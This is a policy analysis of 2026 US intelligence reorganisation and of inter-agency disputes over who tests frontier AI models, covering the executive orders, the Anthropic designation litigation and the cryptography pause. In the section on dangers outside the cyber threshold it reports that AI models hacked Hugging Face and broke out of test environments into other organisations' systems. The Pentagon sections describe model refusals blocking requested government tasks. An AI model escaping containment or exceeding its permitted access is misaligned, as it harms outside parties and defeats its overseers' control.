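The United States has recently been reversing the reform. The DNI's office had just under 2,000 staff when President Trump's second term began. By August 2025 it had about 1,500, and its director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced further cuts. She put the total reduction at more than 40%, while Defense One calculated about 35% in *ODNI to shrink further under new reorganization plan* (2025). Her plan also moved the centres for cyber threats, weapons proliferation and foreign influence into the National Intelligence Council, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025).

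The council then became a main target for cuts. Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, became acting director in June 2026, and within days the office had dismissed six people and sent 45 back to their home agencies (CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*). About 200 staff left between 1 June and early July, which left the office at little more than half its former size. The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* reported that the council had lost about 20 people, including the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe. The cuts largely spared the NCTC, although officials had considered shrinking it the year before.

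Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, thought the office had outgrown its purpose and that many of its borrowed staff belonged back in their own agencies. The senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees accepted that some cuts could be responsible, but warned that large ones would endanger the work Congress had created the office to do. Both positions can be reasonable, because a coordinator needs enough people to understand what the agencies are doing, but not so many that it could do their work for them. Sending borrowed staff back carries a particular risk, because they know whom to call in both the office and their home agencies.

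Jay Clayton, who succeeded Pulte, soon introduced sweeping changes to undo his two predecessors' work, according to *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026). By November he was asking some of the removed staff to return (Political Wire, *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts*, 2026). On 23 November a White House official said that Clayton would also serve as acting national cyber director (MeriTalk, *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*). Putting one person in both jobs prevents disputes between the two office heads over who leads, but it leaves him less time for each job.

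No public evaluation shows whether the cuts made agencies share less or miss more. The staff numbers show how much the office shrank but not how much of the lost work mattered.

### How much the cases can prove

We know about Abdulmutallab and Amri because the system missed them. Inquiries follow failures, and an agency that stops a plot often has good reasons to keep the details secret. The German oversight panel is unusual in also reporting on routine work and successes. One GTAZ working group met 233 times in 2016, and the federal criminal police examined about 440 leads on possible threats that year. German authorities interrupted at least two planned attacks. This record makes the GTAZ look much better than the Amri case does, though the panel's figures do not show whether the police would have stopped those plots without it.

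Counting attacks before and after a reform does not help much either, because serious attacks are rare. If a country suffers an average of five attacks a decade, at random times, and a reform has no effect, it will still see two or fewer in about one decade in eight. If the reform halves the true rate, the country will see two or fewer in only slightly more than half of decades. A decade with few attacks is therefore weak evidence that a reform worked, and by then the threat, the technology and the police budget will also have changed.

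Governments could learn more by testing agencies' ordinary work. Inspectors could place clues about an invented suspect in three agencies' files, then measure how long it takes someone to combine them and see who accepts the case. Homeland Security's inspector general already tests airport screening similarly, by sending undercover staff through checkpoints with mock weapons. In 2015 the press reported that they got through in 67 of 70 attempts.

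## Which US agencies oversee advanced AI, and how was the lead contested in 2026?

In 2026, US officials fought over which agency should lead the government's testing of AI models. At the start of the year, the main tester was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small civilian unit in the Commerce Department. By November, the director of the NSA had the final say on which models needed special scrutiny. CAISI had stopped publishing its findings, and some of its staff were reportedly answering to the White House. The two presidential orders behind this shift are public, but much of what we know about the dispute comes from anonymous officials.

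### What testing a model involves

Government testers focus on *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Federal law does not require developers to submit these models, so testing starts with an agreement to give testers access, often before release. The testers then give the model tasks that matter for security, such as finding a flaw in a program and writing code to exploit it, and compare its results with those of other models.

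Developers frequently supply versions of their models for testing with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. With its safeguards in place, a model trained to refuse hacking requests would score badly because it refused, and the score would not show what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. Some tests take place in classified settings, presumably because a test built around a secret weakness could reveal that weakness to an outsider.

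Scores also depend on how the testers use the model. In *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, Uren (2026) recounts how Mozilla reportedly fixed about 270 flaws in its Firefox browser with the help of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and other AI models. Mozilla gave much of the credit to its harnesses, the software that directs a model's work. Testers with a poor harness could therefore underrate a dangerous model, and building a good harness takes time and skilled staff.

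### What each body brings

CAISI's main assets are its agreements with developers and its measurement staff. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. It also convenes the TRAINS task force, through which specialists from other agencies give feedback on evaluations. But it receives only $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

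Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that CAISI would benefit from more money, because the experts it needs can easily earn more in private companies. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, has sponsored a bill that would write CAISI into law with $20 million a year. He thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

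The NSA has some of the government's best technical cyber specialists and is responsible for securing classified and military networks. Its AI Security Center already works with CAISI on evaluations, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices.

CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, defends most civilian federal networks and advises the operators of critical infrastructure, so it knows who would suffer if a model made hacking easier. By June, however, it was on its third acting director and had lost about a third of its staff in a year. The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, with some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. The three that design nuclear weapons have classified facilities and deep expertise, which the NSA largely lacks, in chemical, biological, radiological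 and nuclear weapons.

The Treasury is responsible for the security of the financial sector but had little to do with AI policy until April 2026, when Anthropic announced the first version of Mythos. The company withheld the model from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called together the heads of the largest banks. The Treasury's interest in AI is only weak evidence against James Q. Wilson's theory that agencies avoid unfamiliar work, because a wave of attacks on banks would be a failure at the department's central task.

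### From safety institute to deleted announcement

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in 2024, under President Biden. The institute's parent agency, NIST, reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after their release. In 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute CAISI and shifted its emphasis from safety to innovation. He also made it the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI. Because CAISI has no founding statute, the administration could make these changes without congressional approval.

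Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026 and lasted four days. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* says the administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The motive is less certain than the removal, because *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports the connection to that dispute only as something some officials felt. Chris Fall replaced Burns.

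On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. The agreements built on earlier partnerships, since renegotiated to fit the new administration's policies. Three days later CAISI removed the announcement from its website. The Journal's unnamed sources said White House officials had told CAISI to do so, and Uren cites a Washington Post account that blamed "sensitivity" at the White House. Neither account suggests that the agreements ended, and CAISI kept testing models.

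### The proposed intelligence centre

The sensitivity probably came from a rival plan. Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, proposed a centre for evaluating AI models under the DNI. Commerce officials opposed giving the intelligence agencies this larger role. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku) quoted one person who called the dispute a "knife fight" between Commerce and the president's national security aides. Its account of the split relies on people who spoke anonymously because the proposal was not yet public. It is unclear whether the centre would have replaced CAISI or worked alongside it.

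The administration had not decided whether to check models at all. The week of CAISI's announcement, Politico reported that officials were considering a government vetting process for new models. Two days later the administration was distancing itself from tighter regulation, and the next day a lobbyist told Politico that "there is no clarity".

### Who decides under Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Cairncross's office reportedly led much of the drafting, but the order did not create his proposed centre or give the DNI any task. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), assigns the design of the tests to three officials: the treasury secretary, the defence secretary acting through the NSA's director, and the homeland security secretary acting through CISA's director.

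They had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests for measuring a model's cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a *covered frontier model*. They had to consult several White House officials and the commerce secretary, who would act through the director of NIST. The order does not name CAISI, even though CAISI was already doing this kind of testing.

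The next sentence lets the NSA's director make "such a determination" after consulting a second group, which includes the national cyber director, the science adviser and CISA's director. The Commerce Department, which houses NIST, is not in this group, so NIST can comment on the benchmark's design but does not have to be consulted on the outcome.

The order is not entirely clear about what the NSA's director determines. The literal reading is that he sets the threshold, since the preceding words are about where to set it. Horizon takes the sentence to mean that he decides whether a particular model is covered. A senator, in a letter discussed below, took it to mean that he decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Setting the threshold would give him more influence, because the threshold determines how many models the scheme covers. On any of these readings, the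 order provides no appeal against his decision.

The three officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and help the government choose those partners. The public may have to wait longer, because the 30 days come before this limited release. The order does not define when the period starts or what happens if the testers need more time. It bars officials from using the section to create a mandatory licensing or approval requirement for new models.

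None of the three departments clearly leads. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the NSA first among the bodies responsible for the benchmark and the Treasury first among those responsible for the framework, whereas Horizon describes the Treasury as jointly leading both. If the three disagree, the dispute will presumably go to the White House.

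Other parts of the order deal with the consequences of better hacking tools. CISA must issue binding instructions for protecting civilian federal networks and help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks obtain defensive tools. The Treasury must form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The order provided no new money for these tasks, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

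### What Memorandum 11 leaves out

Three days later Trump signed a companion directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He addressed it to fifteen officials, including the heads of the CIA, the FBI and the federal personnel office, but not to the commerce secretary. The memorandum assigns no task to the Commerce Department.

Much of the memorandum concerns the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies, which makes the omission less surprising. But some of the tasks are close to work that CAISI was already doing. For example, the defence secretary, acting through the NSA's director, and the DNI had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security, and NIST specialises in measurement methods.

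Under the memorandum, the defence and energy secretaries, the DNI and the NSA must also form partnerships with willing companies to protect the companies' most advanced technology. These partnerships can include exercises in which experts act as attackers. A company that already dealt with CAISI could therefore hear from four more bodies, which have to coordinate their approaches only "when practicable".

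| Body | Role in Executive Order 14409 | Role in Memorandum 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department (CAISI's parent) | Gives advice, through NIST, on the benchmark and framework | None |
| NSA | Helps design the benchmark and framework; its director makes the final determination | Sets testing methods with the DNI; forms partnerships with companies; helps write a joint security strategy |
| CISA | Helps design the benchmark and framework; directs the defence of civilian networks | None by name, though its parent department contributes to the strategy |
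| Energy Department | None | Forms partnerships with companies; contributes to the strategy; develops AI for national security |
| Treasury | Helps design the benchmark and framework; forms the clearinghouse | Contributes to the strategy |
| DNI | None | Directs analysis of foreign AI; shares the NSA's main tasks |

The Commerce Department still had one strong power over AI companies, because it administers export controls. In June, SAN reported, it used this power to make Anthropic block foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's strongest models. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes the result as a nineteen-day shutdown of the models. The department could therefore force a developer to restrict a model, even though it had only an advisory role in the voluntary tests.

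### The halt to CAISI's reports

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the order. CAISI was still testing models internally. According to the Journal's unnamed sources, some officials were upset with Cairncross because they thought the order had assigned CAISI's work to a new group. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together.

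The halt is well supported, because the Associated Press found in November that CAISI was still not publishing, but only anonymous sources say Cairncross was behind it. The official reason became less convincing over time. The order's 60-day period ended on 1 August, and two days later a White House official confirmed that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. A halt meant to last only until the framework was ready should have ended then.

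Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected early, in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work alongside the agency and publish its research where possible. Budd argued that publishing helps outside researchers build on the findings. He also pointed out that CAISI had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid them.

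### The arguments for each side

The intelligence agencies know how governments break into protected networks, so they are well placed to judge whether a model's hacking skills are unusual, and they can use secret techniques in their tests. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends some of the secrecy, arguing that early access gives the government a head start in attack and defence, and that the government would want to keep such knowledge private anyway. The article also suggests there is little to hide yet, since nobody knows how to certify a model as safe.

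These are good reasons for the NSA to test AI models' hacking skills, but they do not show that it has to be in charge. CAISI's agreements already allowed for classified testing, and experts from other agencies could take part. Secrecy is also a poor reason to stop reports on models such as DeepSeek's, which anyone can download and examine.

The NSA may also have a conflict of interest. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* cites a New York Times report, sourced to current and former officials, that the agency was using Mythos experimentally to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. An agency that benefits from a model's hacking skills may judge the danger of those skills differently from one that only defends against them.

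The main argument for a civilian tester is that AI involves much more than hacking. Uren notes that companies also worry about models helping someone make biological or chemical weapons, which is not the NSA's field. He thinks the intelligence agencies should contribute where they have expertise but should not control the whole process. CAISI also lacks some kinds of expertise, but it was already bringing in specialists from other agencies.

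Developers' trust matters because they can refuse to take part. AI analysts told the Journal that companies might worry about security officials deeming a model risky and delaying it. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, praised CAISI's sophisticated testing and its relationships with leading companies, and OpenAI called for the unit to have more resources and responsibilities. But OpenAI has an interest in who examines its products, and companies may like a tester that isn't strict.

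Published results let outsiders check the government's work. CAISI's record here is mixed, since the Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. De Mooy suggests a compromise based on export controls. For decades the government published the technical limits at which encryption products or computers became subject to these controls, but kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, it could publish the kinds of capability that lead to a review, and later the length and outcome of each review, without revealing the tests. This would address most of the reasons for secrecy, though developers might aim just below a very precise threshold.

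Some of the president's advisers, including David Sacks, worried more about testing itself than about which agency ran it. Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's first AI tsar, had reportedly intervened to delay an earlier version of the order. The advisers warned that an overzealous process could slow the release of new models and hinder innovation. The evidence for this is limited so far. De Mooy says OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks while the government was still working out the framework. Export controls caused the longer interruption to Anthropic's models, so it provides little evidence of how testing affects releases.

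### A confidential framework and a move to the White House

The White House discussed the finished framework with companies in August but did not publish it. It was still confidential in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But around the end of October, Cairncross's office declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

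The NSA stated its aim more openly. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August, "We want access to all the models." He did not say which companies were taking part or whether any had given the agency an unreleased model. Defense One noted that "access" could mean several things, from using a company's online service to running a copy on government computers. The White House had also told developers that the testing programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, so it would not cover all the models Kosiba wanted.

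Meanwhile, CAISI lost another director in July, when Fall resigned after about three months. The head of NIST took over as acting director while keeping his own job. By October the unit had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

On 4 October Trump put the DNI, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) names three other members, who run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology office and the federal personnel office. None comes from the Commerce Department. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and what the government should do about them. Its charter also calls for a review of how the government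 receives reports of hacks and other incidents, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. The force gives the DNI influence over general AI policy but does not make the intelligence agencies responsible for testing models, a role Cairncross had proposed for them in May.

A week later the White House was planning to bring three senior CAISSI officials under its direction. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters summary of a report by The Information, says they were to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. An unnamed White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. An unnamed Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the unit six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal. Each account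 favors the side it came from, and neither specifies the coordination problems.

In November two former officials, also speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This is probably the same arrangement. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the unit more attention and money. The public can hardly judge which is happening as long as the unit publishes nothing.

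Later that month the White House chose Clayton as acting replacement for Cairncross. If the October plan went ahead and the reporting lines have not changed, some of CAISSI's senior staff now report partly to Clayton in his White House role, while he also heads the intelligence agencies.

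## What gaps have divided mandates left in US oversight of AI?

The clearest AI case of a coordination gap came in June, when a Commerce Department export order cut off parts of the NSA from a model they were using. Several better-known episodes are weaker examples because politics, a personal feud, a staff shortage or the newness of the problem explains them at least as well as divided mandates do. The long argument over who should test AI models was not in itself a coordination gap.

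### Dangers outside the cyber threshold

Executive Order 14409 selects models for special scrutiny based only on their hacking skill. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen but was mediocre at finding software flaws would fall below the classified threshold.

The order does not require anyone to test for that danger, though CAISSI and the Energy Department's weapons laboratories could do the work. In August the administration discussed with company executives whether to review new models for risks involving biological weapons, classified systems and communications networks linked to nuclear weapons, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Hindustan Times. Officials therefore knew about the omission within about two months. They have not said publicly who would carry out such reviews.

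The omission began as a policy choice, since a single AI agency working under the same order would have had the same cyber-only threshold. The choice probably had less to do with politics than with how new the problem was, because Mythos had just shown what a model could do to software. But it left the task unassigned. The NSA can say that biology is not its field, the Energy Department that the order gives it no role, and CAISSI that it depends on developers' consent. This has caused no known harm so far.

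It is also unclear who is responsible when a model escapes its developer's control. In July, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner. Anthropic also disclosed that some of its models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. These escapes happened during testing, when the government may not yet have seen the model.

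The FBI investigates hacking, but the main federal hacking law generally punishes intentional break-ins, and nobody seems to have intended these. CISA can help the victim but cannot order a developer to switch off a model. By early August the administration had said little publicly except that officials were monitoring the OpenAI hack, according to The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*. Trump's Super Intelligence Force has since been assigned to review how the government learns of such incidents, which suggests the existing channels were inadequate.

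A single responsible body would have given OpenAI an obvious office to call. It might not have prevented the hack, because, judging by OpenAI's admission, at least some of the delay happened inside the company.

### Open-weight models

On 4 August, White House officials told AI companies that the testing programme would leave out open-weight models, including Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Yicai's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports that the government would ask for only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability.

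A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for misuse, add safeguards later and cut off a customer. If it instead publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), it cannot recall the copies, and users may be able to remove the safeguards. Testing before release is therefore more useful for an open model, because it is the last chance to act on a warning. The exemption matters more as open models improve. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, part of a wave of open models that rival the best American ones.

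Cairncross said that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, and that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, argues that open models help AI develop and make it more secure. A voluntary American scheme could also hardly persuade Moonshot to hand over a model early, but that practical obstacle does not apply to American open models such as Meta's Llama and Nvidia's Nemotron. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted mandatory reviews of both open and closed models, though his company would benefit if its open competitors faced the same rules.

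The White House chose the exemption deliberately and would have given a single agency the same instruction, so the exemption is not a coordination gap. Divided mandates matter more after release, when anyone can download and test an open model. Trump's June memorandum put the DNI in charge of analysing foreign AI, and CAISSI's staff had already exposed flaws in DeepSeek's models. But intelligence analysts write mainly for officials, and CAISSI has stopped publishing. A hospital deciding whether to run a new Chinese model on its own computers may therefore find no current federal assessment, more because CAISSI stopped publishing than because of the exemption.

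### CISA's wait for Mythos

In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 organisations. CISA was not among them, according to Axios' *Scoop*, although the NSA was using the model and Commerce Department testers were reportedly examining it. Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model's capabilities, so the agency knew about the danger, but it could not run the model on the civilian networks it protects or use that experience to advise power companies and banks.

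CISA received full access to Mythos Preview in early June, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. Cairncross's office had not set clear parameters for using the model, and technology officials elsewhere in the government had privately complained that the office had not briefed them properly on how to scan for flaws with it. This lack of guidance is the closest the episode came to blocked joint action, though nobody is known to have refused to take part.

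A mission boundary is an unlikely reason that CISA lacked access to the model, because defending civilian networks is CISA's central task and no known law or order kept the model from it. The most direct explanation for April is that Anthropic chose the first recipients. That explains less about the following weeks, when Cairncross and other officials were negotiating wider access for civilian agencies. The Treasury was negotiating too.

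CISA's weakness may also have delayed access. The agency had already lost many staff, and Trump proposed cutting its budget by up to $707 million. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, told Congress that its resources were "more limited than I would like". The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the administration had forced out nearly all of the agency's senior career officials. But Axios could not establish whether these problems had delayed access, and CISA and Anthropic declined to comment.

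Whatever first caused the delay, it was partly a coordination gap, because one federal body had the model and another that needed it did not. A single cybersecurity agency could have used the model on both military and civilian networks from April. The NSA's British counterparts said they had access through their country's AI Security Institute, a civilian testing body. The American agencies had no such shared route to the model. There is no public evidence that attackers exploited the roughly two-month delay.

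### The Pentagon's blacklist and the NSA's exception

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government. That September it demanded that the models be available for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's later court petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon moved to cut the company off in February 2026, and in March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally designated it a supply-chain risk. The designation let the department exclude Anthropic's products from its own systems and from work that contractors do for it.

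A month later, Axios reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview anyway. One source said its use was spreading elsewhere in the department. NSA officials argued that finding flaws in military systems would be much harder without the model, and a senior official who had recently left compared giving it up completely to "unilateral disarmament".

In mid-July the Air Force wrote to several large defence companies, telling them to remove Anthropic's products from software used in weapons and control systems by 1 September. About a month later the companies learned they did not have to do so immediately, though the outcome of the litigation could reverse this. A contractor that had acted promptly on the first letter could have spent weeks replacing software it was allowed to keep.

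This only looks like conflicting action by two parts of government, because Hegseth has authority over the NSA. The single body in the test already existed, and it both banned the supplier and relied on it. According to Defense One, the NSA had obtained carve-outs for its work with the company, so senior officials probably knew about the exception and tolerated it.

Politics and personalities explain more of the split policy than divided mandates do. Hegseth and Amodei were quarrelling in public, and reversing the designation would have looked like a concession. Anthropic also announced Mythos only after the designation, so officials who excluded the company in March may not have known that their own cyber specialists would badly want its next model. The split policy is also defensible, because a model's refusal during a military operation could get people killed, while a refusal when helping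 engineers look for flaws is an inconvenience.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth relied on two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

| | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law used for the designation | A defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
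| Ruling | August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government by two votes to one |
| Was it retaliation for the company's speech? | Yes | No, the reason was Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | The court permanently blocked this designation | This designation remains in force |

The exclusion remains in place because the government needed to win only one of the cases. The 2018 act defines supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that this required malice, but the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found the department's concern justified without malice. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested.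 The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which left the department unsure whether the model would work when needed.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The government had also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Most software suppliers can send updates, so this reading could apply far beyond one company. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* likewise warns that the government could now use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict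 with its needs.

The act allows an exclusion only if "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The NSA's exception seems awkward for the government here, because it suggests that the department could judge the risk of each use separately. The government could answer that a supervised experiment is weak evidence about software spread across thousands of contractors' systems.

Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider. It argued that Congress had aimed the law at hostile foreign actors, that Hegseth had bypassed the required notice and chance to respond, and that the majority had ignored clear evidence of retaliation. The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive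 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would take the case, but based this on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

### The export order that cut off the NSA

On 12 June, the Commerce Department issued an order barring foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Brennan Center, the order apparently followed another company's warning that foreign adversaries could get around the models' limits on finding software flaws. Parts of the NSA then temporarily lost access to Mythos 5. CISA had access to a different model, Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover.

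The order was about foreigners, so it did not have to affect an American intelligence agency. Most likely, Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from the rest and switched the models off more widely, which would fit De Mooy's account of a shutdown. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

This is conflicting action between separate departments. Commerce, using its power over exports, interrupted the NSA's cyber work. A single body responsible for both would have had good reason to exempt its own staff, or at least warn them, before issuing the order. It is not publicly known whether Commerce realised that the NSA would lose access. If it did not, split information caused the conflict, much as it did when soldiers shot down the border agency's drone.

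Some observers wondered whether the Pentagon's feud with Anthropic had influenced the export-control order, which the administration's allies denied. Timing better explains why officials used export controls. Trump had signed the executive order on testing only ten days earlier, and the classified tests did not exist yet, so officials who feared a dangerous loophole used a power they already had. But timing does not explain why nobody protected the NSA's access, a failure that better coordination could have prevented.

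### The request to pause cryptography research

Cryptography protects data with mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard for an attacker to solve. In 2026, private companies found weaknesses that mattered to both NIST, which writes the civilian standards, and the NSA.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 30 November, the company published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of NIST's new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. But researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had also found weaknesses in older cryptography that still protects the internet, and they kept the details private.

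*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes secret discussions that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testers that they were progressing faster than expected. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did.

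Other reports describe a narrower request. Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* says the agency wanted the two companies to limit the research to tightly defined teams that coordinated closely with it. The NSA made the request before it became public in early December. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed a new and valid discovery but said there was no immediate danger.

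The NSA's worry is understandable. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the research from companies that are responsible for their own security. Adversaries already collect encrypted data, hoping to read it later, and replacing old cryptography takes years. A White House memo gives federal agencies until the end of 2030 or 2031, depending on the type of cryptography, to convert their most important systems, and until 2035 to convert the rest.

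On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that announced no pause. The companies argued that testing a model before release shows what it can do and gives defenders time to act. "Slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries," they wrote (quoted in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026). But they were restricting access to the research, tightening security around their most advanced models and withholding their methods, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. In effect, they continued the research but gave up much of the openness Anthropic had shown in July. They also promised to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

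In a separate public assessment on 3 December, the civilian standards agency NIST (2026) said it had examined the results reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. This was not a verdict on the secret discoveries, which concern older cryptography. According to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*, NIST promised to re-examine how long the older methods would remain adequate and to publish a faster timetable for retiring them, but gave no new dates.

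NIST and the NSA both told organisations to change their cryptography faster, and their public advice did not conflict. The day before NIST's statement, the NSA had called the discoveries a significant threat. In a second statement, with CISA and Cairncross's office, it had added that they did not yet pose "an immediate and widespread threat", according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. The main disagreement was between the NSA and the companies, so it was not a coordination gap between public bodies. A merged agency would still have had to weigh warning people against the risk of helping attackers.

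Keeping the agencies separate probably helped. The NSA also has a conflict of interest in cryptography, because it could benefit from a secret weakness in another country's codes, so its judgement alone might not have reassured everyone. Its public call to replace the vulnerable methods is evidence against the suspicion that it wanted to keep them for itself, and NIST's statement gave users a second opinion from an agency that does not spy. But NIST had its own staffing problems. CyberScoop quotes an official there who said that its queue of encryption work would be in much better shape if it had not lost people. Those losses could slow the move to safer systems, even if the agencies coordinate well.

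The novelty of the situation mattered more in this dispute than politics or personalities, which seem to have mattered little. Officials had little experience of private companies using AI to discover such weaknesses and having to agree with the government on what to disclose.

VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thinks the government's handling of the cryptography problem was smart. He does not name the models or explain the decisions. If he is right, the programme is less voluntary than Trump's order suggests, and civilian agencies and Congress may not know enough to judge whether the NSA is using its influence well.

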